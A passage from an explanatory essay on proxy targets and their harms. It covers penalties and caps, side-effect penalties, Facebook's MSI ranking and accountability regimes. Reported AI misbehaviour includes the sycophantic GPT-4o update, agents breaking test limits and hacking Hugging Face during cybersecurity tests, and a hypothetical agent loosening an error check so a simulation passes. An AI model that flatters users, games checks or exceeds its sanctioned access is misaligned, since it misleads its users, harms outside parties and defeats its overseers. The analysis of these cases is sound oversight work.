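A penalty term is an amount subtracted from the target for each unit of measured harm. If the company subtracts 2 minutes per car, the app stops at *q* = 200, where an extra car saves exactly 2 minutes. The table compares this penalty with one based on only half the harm and with a cap of 250 cars.

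| Rule | Cars diverted | Drivers' gain | Residents' loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 per car | 200 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Cap of 250 cars | 250 | 687.5 | 500 | 187.5 |
| Penalty of 1 per car | 300 | 750 | 600 | 150 |
| Drivers' time only | 400 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The net benefit is 200 − 0.005(*q* − 200)², so a small error in the number of cars reduces it only slightly. A penalty that captures only half the harm still achieves three-quarters of the possible benefit, which is a good reason not to wait for a perfect measurement. The correct penalty maximises the drivers' gain minus the residents' loss, but it still leaves the residents worse off by 400 without compensating them.

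### How a penalty becomes a second faulty proxy

A penalty needs a measure of the harm and an exchange rate between that harm and the target, such as 2 minutes per diverted car. The system can then compare the harm and benefit of every decision, and it will divert more cars on days when diversions save more time.

With the penalty of 1 per car, the company underestimates the harm equally on every side street. Suppose instead that it applies the full penalty of 2 minutes per car but has traffic counters on only half the side streets. The app will favour the streets without counters. If those are just as fast, all 400 cars will go there and the net benefit will be zero, but the company will measure no harm and appear to have solved the problem.

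A penalty is part of the target, so like any other target, it can leave things out. A penalty that counts only noise will favour streets where cars are quiet, even if children are crossing them. The company can make this less likely by moving its counters at random. It should also keep at least one measure of harm, such as a survey of residents, out of the penalty to check whether the penalty is working.

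### Why systems settle on the limit

With a constraint, the company only has to decide how much harm is too much, not how much harm to accept for each gain in the target. The app may then do anything that stays within the limit.

The app uses the full cap of 250 cars because a 251st would save about another 1.5 minutes. Laufer and colleagues write that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. A property developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will usually build only the minimum, because each extra one reduces profit. Once the limit is met, the constraint gives no reason to reduce harm further. A constraint that is too loose has no effect, as with a cap of 450 on an app that would stop at 400 anyway. Whoever sets a limit should therefore choose a level they would accept every day, since the system will probably reach it every day.

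It also matters which value is the target and which is the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access while staying within a budget. Money and access count in both arrangements, but the companies will tend to provide the minimum access and the agency will tend to spend its whole budget. Making the most important value the target doesn't always work, though, since a car designed only for safety would never be driven.

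When conditions change, a penalty lets the number of diverted cars adjust, while a cap keeps the same limit. Suppose roadworks raise the drivers' saving to 6*q* − 0.005*q*². A penalty of 2 per car now leads to 400 diverted cars and a net benefit of 800, which is the best possible result. The cap still allows only 250 cars and gives 687.5. But if more than 250 cars would block the street and stop ambulances getting through, the cap would prevent this and the penalty would not. The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar comparison between taxes and quotas in 1974. Limits are better when harm rises steeply beyond some point, and a company can combine a limit with a penalty for the harm below it.

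### Guardrails that move

A constraint applies to every route the app chooses, whereas people check a guardrail metric when they decide whether to release or keep a change. The metric can therefore be based on information that the software could not check on every trip, such as a survey or the ambulance service's monthly records, but it requires someone willing to stop a launch.

Guardrails can fail through a series of small increases. Suppose a company allows each update to increase traffic on residential streets by up to 2% over the previous version. After ten updates that each use the full allowance, traffic has risen by about 22%, though every update has passed. Teams have an incentive to use the allowance for the same reason that the app uses its cap. The company can prevent this by measuring each update's increase against traffic on a fixed date, preferably one before it began diverting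 cars.

### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

The approaches so far require the company to know which harm to measure. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have tried to penalise side effects in general. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that learns to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because knocking it over doesn't reduce its reward. Nobody could list everything the robot shouldn't break, so Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising its impact on its surroundings.

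Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a way to measure impact in a 2020 paper on what they called attainable utility preservation. They gave the system some extra goals, which could be random, and penalised actions that changed how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the new reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the system could do on extra goal *i* after taking that action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs an intact vase, so the robot is penalised even if its designers never considered vases. Turner and others later tested the method in SafeLife, a game full of fragile patterns that a careless player destroys. A single random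 extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects with little loss of performance on the main task.

The penalty depends on what the system compares its actions with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that a bad comparison creates new incentives to misbehave. If the system compares the room with how it looked at the start, it can lower its penalty by stopping other people from changing anything. If it compares the room with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen off without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as the formula does, removes this incentive. A navigation company also has to choose a comparison. If it uses last month's traffic, it counts the cars it has been sending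 down a street for years as normal.

The formula also protects the system's own options, which may not be the ones bystanders care about. In 2022 Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed rewarding a system partly for how well others can pursue their own goals after it acts. This is closer to what residents need, but someone has to estimate those goals, which brings back part of the original problem.

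More recent work penalises unusual behaviour instead. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued in 2025 that a proxy often matches the real aim while a system behaves normally, but stops matching it once the system optimises hard. They penalised a system for departing from the situations and actions typical of a trusted reference system. In one test, the target was average speed in simulated traffic. Earlier researchers had found that an automated car could raise the average by stopping on a slip road, which held up the cars behind it but let the motorway flow freely. The penalty reduced this kind of exploitation, but it leaves in place any harm the reference system already does. Nearly all the evidence for side-effect penalties comes from games and simulations, so they supplement consultation with the people affected and do not replace it.

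### A framework for deciding where to count a cost

A company also has to decide which part of the organisation should count a cost once someone has found it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose six steps:

1. Write down the original optimisation, which serves the goals of the people who set it up.
2. Identify everyone else it affects and what they want, and classify each unexpected effect as a benefit or a drawback.
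3. Find the bad practice that caused the effect.
4. Choose a way to quantify the effect, such as cost-benefit analysis, a tax, a cap, or a social welfare function, which adds up different people's gains and losses.
5. Look for connections and feedback loops that could spread the effect or make it larger.
6. Choose the layer of the system at which to count it.

They consider three causes drawn from the sociologist Robert Merton. Ignorance means the designers lacked knowledge of the system or the people in it. Error means they relied on a false assumption or faulty reasoning. Immediacy of interests means they wanted a quick result and neglected later effects.

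The framework has four layers, each with its own constraints and its own quantity to minimise:

| Layer | Task | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Allocates resources and takes direct action | *f*ₚ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + γ*E*⁻(*x*) − δ*E*⁺(*x*) |
| Regulatory | Sets rules, charges and subsidies | *f*ᵣ(*x*) = *f*ₚ(*x*) + *T*(*x*) − *S*(*x*) |
| Supervisory | Monitors results and corrects them | *f*ₛ(*x*) = ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*\*‖² + η*E*⁻(*x*) − θ*E*⁺(*x*) |
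| Strategic | Plans for the long term | *f*ₗ(*x*) = α*f*ᵣ(*x*) + β*g*(*x*) + κ*h*(*x*) |

*x* is the decision and *f*(*x*) is its cost to the people who set the original goals. *E*⁻ and *E*⁺ are the drawbacks and benefits for others at that layer, *T* is a tax and *S* is a subsidy. *M*(*x*) is the measured result and *M*\* is the desired one. At the strategic layer, *g* measures failure to meet the system's long-term goals, and *h* measures failure to meet the goals of everyone involved. The Greek letters are weights. The supervisory layer can revise its weights as results come in, so that a growing harm counts for more next time.

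Nokhiz and colleagues' main example is a company that gives each employee a time slot at the water cooler to shorten the queue. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if employee *i* has slot *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*ⱼ be the number of people in slot *j*. The company minimises Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ), the total loss from waiting. Everyone gets exactly one slot, and no slot may exceed its capacity Γⱼ. The queue shrinks, but colleagues stop meeting, and the company may lose ideas, trust and eventually staff. Because managers left employees out of the decision, Nokhiz and colleagues attribute the harm to ignorance and count the employees as external stakeholders, even though they work at the company.

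To correct the problem, they add a term for each pair of employees *i* and *l*. It equals *C*ᵢₗ if the two have different slots and −*B*ᵢₗ if they share one. The company now minimises Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ) plus the sum of these terms. They place the correction in the supervisory layer, where the company would notice that productivity was falling short.

Suppose there are four employees and two slots, and *n* people in a slot waste *n*² minutes between them. Splitting the group evenly wastes 8 minutes in total and putting all four in one slot wastes 16, so the original target favours the even split. Now let *B* and *C* both be 2 for all six pairs. With an even split, two pairs meet and four don't, which gives 8 − 4 + 8 = 12. If everyone goes together, the total is 16 − 12 = 4, so the best schedule is now to let them all go at once.

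Nokhiz and colleagues first describe *C* as the cost of an interaction, such as lost working time, but their formula applies it when two people don't meet. The formula makes sense only if *C* is the cost of missing a conversation, and then it may count the same conversation twice, once as a loss and once as a benefit. Conversations also have value in the model only for what they add to productivity. An employee's enjoyment of talking to her friends counts only if it helps the company, so the correction may be another faulty proxy.

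They treat the other two causes more briefly. Their example of error is a company that trains hiring software on biased past data, which they correct by requiring every group's hiring rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. They call this cap-and-trade, but nobody trades anything, so it is an ordinary constraint. Their example of immediacy of interests is a company that discounts heavily to raise quarterly sales. They add λ*W*(*x*) to its sales target, where *W* is the company's profit plus the customers' gain minus the harm to others. This will change very little if the company chooses a tiny λ.

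*Rethinking Optimization* is a position paper. Nokhiz and colleagues illustrate their framework with three cases but did not test it in a real organisation. They acknowledge that finding everyone affected and choosing the weights remain difficult, and that their method can't settle how to weigh an hour of road-building time against a family's home. The framework is most useful as a checklist that makes such choices harder to overlook.

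### Facebook's new target

Replacing a proxy requires another measurable quantity that is closer to what people want. It also helps if people can't easily adapt their behaviour to the new measure. Publishers and politicians readily change what they post to score higher, but hospital patients don't fall ill to raise their score on a medical risk scale.

Facebook's change of target in 2018 is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, shared more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists those that Gizmodo has published. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the new target, meaningful social interactions (MSI), as a way to improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes another motive found in the documents. Comments,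 likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook gave points to each interaction a post produced. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. It adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that the company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to help set the weights. Respondents said that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction.

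But a comment could earn 30 points whether it was kind or furious. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One, about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If Facebook counted all of them as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment.

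The angry-face emoji had the same problem. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had affected someone more strongly emotionally than a like would suggest, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* quotes an employee's early warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

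By the company's own measures, the new target largely worked. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as expected, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users told Facebook's researchers that their feeds had got worse, and its data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In an internal report of April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The resulting politics also affects Poles and Spaniards who have never used Facebook.

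The parties and Peretti had reasons to blame the algorithm for their own choices, and BuzzFeed's business depended on Facebook's traffic. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and the scoring system explains why negative posts would have done well.

Employees proposed several repairs. One was to show fewer "deep reshares", posts whose original author the viewer neither knows nor follows. Another was to remove "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz, Input and an internal post, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, together give the outcomes:

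| Proposed change | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Show fewer deep reshares | Introduced a version in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| Remove downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted it in spring 2020 |
| Remove downstream MSI for all posts | Made changes in a few countries, but Zuckerberg resisted going further |
| Give the angry reaction less weight | Eventually reduced its weight to zero |
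| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Began expanding tests in August 2021 |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team that proposed extending the downstream change, recorded Zuckerberg's answer in April 2020. He was open to testing it, but, she wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Any change that reduced the harm by reducing heated comments would also reduce MSI, so it would probably not meet this condition.

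Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. Stone was surely right that Facebook didn't create these divisions, but his reply does not address its researchers' narrower claim that the new target rewarded people for making them worse.

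### Whether calmer feeds cost engagement

Zuckerberg's condition assumes that a repair might greatly reduce engagement, and outsiders have since tested this on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reordered people's feeds without the company's help. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), details the design and results.

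In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study using a browser extension that could rearrange their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Everyone had an ordinary feed for three days. For the next seven days, one of two experiments moved flagged posts far down the feed for about half of its 727 participants, and the other added flagged posts for about half of its 529. The rest kept their ordinary feeds as controls.

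| Compared with the control group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after the study (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth while using the feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

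The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth after the study to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. That is striking for one week, but the intervals almost reach zero, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. The participants used X on a computer, at least 5% of their feed was political, and an election was approaching, so the results may not apply to the average user.

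The researchers found no statistically significant change in visits, time on X, reposts or likes, and they conclude that any effect on engagement would be small. But people who saw fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group, a drop of more than a third. The difference could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a loss that a company would care about.

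*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 9,386 desktop users were randomly assigned to a control group or one of five alternative rankings that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations on average, a very small effect. Active use also changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. Users reported more negative experiences, and there was no effect on well-being.

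Both experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so publishers had no new reason to write differently. If a platform demoted hostile posts for all its users, the Polish party might go back to posting good news, and the effect could be larger than in the experiments. The party might instead learn to avoid demotion by writing posts that express only three of the eight attitudes, because demotion works like a heavy penalty on harm as measured by the language model's judgement.

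### Running less of the system, or none

A company can also keep its target and limit how far the system pursues it. When 400 cars are diverted, the last 50 save drivers a total of only 12.5 minutes but harm residents by the equivalent of 100 minutes. In many optimised systems, backing off slightly from the optimum barely worsens performance on the target, while the harm falls roughly in proportion to how far the system backs off. A company can therefore make this first reduction even if it has no idea how to put a value on the harm.

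Facebook's *Big Levers* post proposed a one-month experiment with limits of this kind in countries at risk of violence, with 3% of users in three test groups and 1% in a control group. One group would have a speed limit on posts that were spreading quickly through chains of reshares. Another would see fewer posts that were two or more reshares from their source, and the third would have no downstream MSI. The team preferred measures that didn't depend on a post's content, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in these countries. It also thought such measures were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. But a speed limit slows flood warnings as well as rumours. Facebook planned to track "Essential Content" alongside inflammatory posts, MSI and the number of visits.

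Limits on scale help people less when the harm is concentrated. Two hundred cars a morning are still a lot if they all pass one school. A rival may also serve the customers the company turns away, leaving the residents no better off.

Withdrawing a system requires an acceptable fallback. OpenAI could replace its flattering ChatGPT update with the previous version within days, but a hospital with no other way to choose patients for a care programme may not be able to switch off its software as quickly. In the traffic example, withdrawing the diversions and leaving the app uncontrolled both have a net benefit of zero, though residents would much prefer withdrawal. If the harm were more than 2 minutes per car, withdrawal would be better overall than leaving the app uncontrolled. If it were more than 4 minutes, even the first diverted car would do more harm than good, so no cap above zero would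 be worth having. Laufer and colleagues add that when people disagree deeply about the objectives, refusing to use the tool is sometimes the right choice.

Withdrawing a recommendation doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. When people on X switched off the algorithm, the activists it had led them to follow stayed in their feeds. Drivers who learned a shortcut from an app can keep taking it after the app stops recommending it, so the residents may still need speed bumps.

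## Giving someone inside the organisation the duty and power to act

Most of these remedies make a company do worse on its own target. In the traffic example, a penalty of 2 minutes per car takes away 200 of the 800 minutes that drivers were saving. The engineers are unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily, and the residents cannot force them to. The target therefore needs an owner inside the company who answers for its effects and has the power to change it.

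### What an owner needs

If the navigation company makes its head of routing the owner of the travel-time target, it should put her name in writing before anything goes wrong. Waiting until residents complain will leave it with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Naming a committee of twelve would leave much the same problem.

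Software cannot fill the post. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist with an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. Either could make the simulation finish by loosening an error check. The scientist knows that this could damage her career, but the agent has no career, and any consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben concludes that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The same rule is sensible for people. For example, a routing team whose bonus depends on travel time should not decide alone whether its update is safe for residents.

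The owner also needs the authority to stop a launch and to decide whether it restarts. Without the power to stop it, she is only an adviser, like the Facebook team whose fix needed Mark Zuckerberg's approval. If the product manager can relaunch the update the next morning, the head of routing has only delayed it.

The head of routing has to get her information partly from outside the product team. Wells Fargo, an American bank, shows the danger of relying on the people whose results are in question. Its branch staff had sales targets, and some met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, perhaps as many as 3.5 million. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years but kept the targets. An investigation for its independent directors found in 2017 that the retail division's risk managers reported to the division's head, who had played down the problem to the board.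 The head of routing should get residents' complaints and the ambulance service's records directly, not summarised by the routing team.

Repairs also cost money. If counting cars on the side streets costs $50,000 and the head of routing has no budget, she has to ask the product team to pay for evidence against its own update. Even without refusing, the team can postpone the work until next year, and drivers will keep using the side streets in the meantime.

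Finally, her pay should not depend only on the target. Suppose she earns a bonus of $10 for every minute that the update saves drivers each morning. Diverting 400 cars earns her $8,000 and diverting 200 earns her $6,000, so protecting the residents costs her $2,000. If the company also deducts $10 for every minute of harm to residents, she earns nothing for diverting 400 cars and $2,000 for diverting 200, so diverting 200 becomes her best choice. But the deduction depends on measures that she may be able to influence. Where harm is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a fixed salary is safer. The company can also delay bonuses long enough for slow harms to appear. In 2015 British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them.

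### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models by having them answer prompts, rating the answers, and adjusting them to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes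 together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes included new ways of using fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

This could happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for likely approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone. If OpenAI adds approval with weight *w*, the totals are 8 + 5*w* and 6 + 9*w*, so the flattering answer wins once *w* is greater than ½, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

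Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and users' choices between pairs of answers. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the model was good for people.

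OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches.

The best warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its launch. Some said the new version felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether this unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

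The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Someone at OpenAI clearly had the authority to reverse a release quickly. But the testers who sensed a problem before the launch could not stop it, because the decision belonged to people who trusted the numbers. Few products would launch if one tester's vague discomfort could block them indefinitely, but OpenAI could have delayed the launch while someone found out what felt wrong. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would probably have lost little from a short delay.

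### What became of the promises

OpenAI's posts contain two sets of promises. In the shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and more control to users. The later post is mostly about how OpenAI approves launches. By late 2026 there was good public evidence for only some of the promised changes.

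| Promise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | Kept for GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI published a score of 0.052 for its main model, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better) |
| Offer a choice of default personalities | Kept; OpenAI introduced several with GPT-5 |
| Explore wider public input on how ChatGPT behaves | OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and changed some of its guidelines |
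| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | OpenAI publishes release notes, but outsiders can't tell which changes it leaves out |
| Add a testing phase for volunteers "in some cases" | Too loosely worded for anyone to say that OpenAI broke it |
| Block launches over bad behaviour, even when the A/B results are good | Hard to verify, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace |

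OpenAI ran the sycophancy tests itself and published the scores in the GPT-5 system card, a safety document that accompanies the model. The scores show that the company began measuring the problem, but not what it would do if a popular model scored badly.

The promise about blocking launches matters most, because an owner who keeps it will sometimes have to disappoint customers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users protested that they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. This was the earlier version, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn, and users may have had good reasons to want it. But the episode shows how much pressure an owner may face when the safer product is less popular.

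Most of the harm from the April update probably fell on ChatGPT's users, but when a chatbot encourages someone's anger, the person they are angry with can be harmed too. Suppose a man asks whether his sister is cheating him out of an inheritance, and ChatGPT agrees that she must be. He may click thumbs-up and send her a vicious letter. His sister isn't part of the conversation, so she can't rate the reply.

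OpenAI relied on its own staff and users for its checks, and the volunteer phase it promised would add more users. These people may notice harm to others, but none of them has the job of speaking for the sister. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act quickly when users complained, so its rollback is weak evidence of how it would respond to behaviour that users enjoyed but that harmed other people.

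### When another company bears the cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agents "went rogue", because they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, under conditions OpenAI had chosen.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, a day after making the connection. A week later it added that the models had used accounts on four other services in the same incident.

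OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents breaking the limits of their tests. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's finding was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

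OpenAI also had monitoring software, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who wasn't sure why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly monitor its agents. OpenAI had the information and a tool that could have provided more, but neither reached anyone with the duty to use it.

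OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, and published its own technical report on the same day. The independent review was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May and the decisions of 5 July, so the review could not establish why nobody acted on them. Whoever pays for a review can limit it by choosing the question, even if the reviewers are free to reach their own conclusions.

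In response to the breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of the latest models it planned to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and delayed its largest planned training run. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. Forlini reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI may have taken this from its existing research budget instead of spending extra.

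None of that money went to Hugging Face. OpenAI helped investigate and gave Hugging Face special access to its models to improve its defences. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*, Delangue asked for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed. OpenAI's later $1 billion pledge, covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), may do a great deal of good, but it is for protecting essential American services and doesn't compensate Hugging Face.

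*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants the court to prevent a repeat and that OpenAI says the case has no merit. A court order against future breaches would not pay for the damage from the Hugging Face hack.

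OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The most promising internal change is that after the most serious alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders therefore need evidence to continue, whereas the testers in the ChatGPT case needed strong evidence to stop a launch. This rule suits rare and severe harms. It would not suit complaints about traffic, because a navigation company that stopped its app after each one would hardly ever be able to run it.

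### Naming an executive by law

OpenAI wrote its own rules and can change them. British banks have less freedom, because Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the financial crisis and a series of banking scandals. Since March 2016, banks have had to give their regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. The regulators also approve people for the most senior jobs. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can take action against the senior manager responsible for that area, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

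The TSB case shows how the regime works. In April 2018 this British bank moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of its 5.2 million customers struggling to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. Checking on the supplier was part of his job, so he could not blame it for everything. But his fine came five years after the failure and was tiny compared with the bank's.

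It is unclear how much the regime has improved banks' behaviour. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, surveyed firms for its 2020 evaluation, about 95% said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator favourable answers, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime for comparison. Regulators have penalised few senior managers, which could mean either that the threat of penalties deters misconduct or that it is weak. The regime also requires a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the government proposed halving the burden.

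Management standards carry milder penalties, or none. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, requires managers to assign responsibilities, assess how the systems could affect people and society, and review the results regularly. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, and a company that fails may lose its certificate. The American government's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is similar and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, but following it is voluntary.

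These standards are too new for good evidence on whether they reduce harm, but studies of ISO 14001, an older environmental management standard, offer a comparison. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American factories with the certificate cut their pollution more than similar factories without it. In 2011 Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that factories that had adopted the standard superficially did no better than uncertified ones. A certificate is some evidence that a company has an owner for its target, but it doesn't prove that the owner ever uses her power.

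A named-executive rule would help most with a target like the navigation company's, where the harm continues for years while managers change. A new head of routing would sign for the target when she took the job, so she would have to ask what was wrong with it. The rule would help less if the law protected only customers. British bankers answer mainly for obligations that financial regulators enforce, so a similar regime for navigation apps would first need a rule protecting residents.

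### Writing down the target and its costs

An incoming owner needs a written record of what the target is, what it leaves out and what went wrong before. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a document, called a Reward Report. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, and the system's engineering, evaluation and maintenance.

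The navigation company might fill in some of the fields like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Drivers' travel time, minus 2 minutes for each car on a side street |
| Oversight metrics | Speeds near schools and a survey of residents; both stay out of the target so that they can be used to check it |
| Known failure modes | The app favours streets that have no traffic counters |
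| Stakeholders | Drivers, residents, schoolchildren, ambulance patients, the city council |
| Recourse | A telephone line for residents; the head of routing answers within ten days |
| Evaluation validity | A/B tests on drivers miss delays that affect both groups |
| Reporting cadence | Every six months |
| Update triggers | Traffic on any side street rises by 10%, or the residents' panel asks for an audit |
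| Changelog | 3 March: reduced the daily limit on one street after a paramedic's warning |

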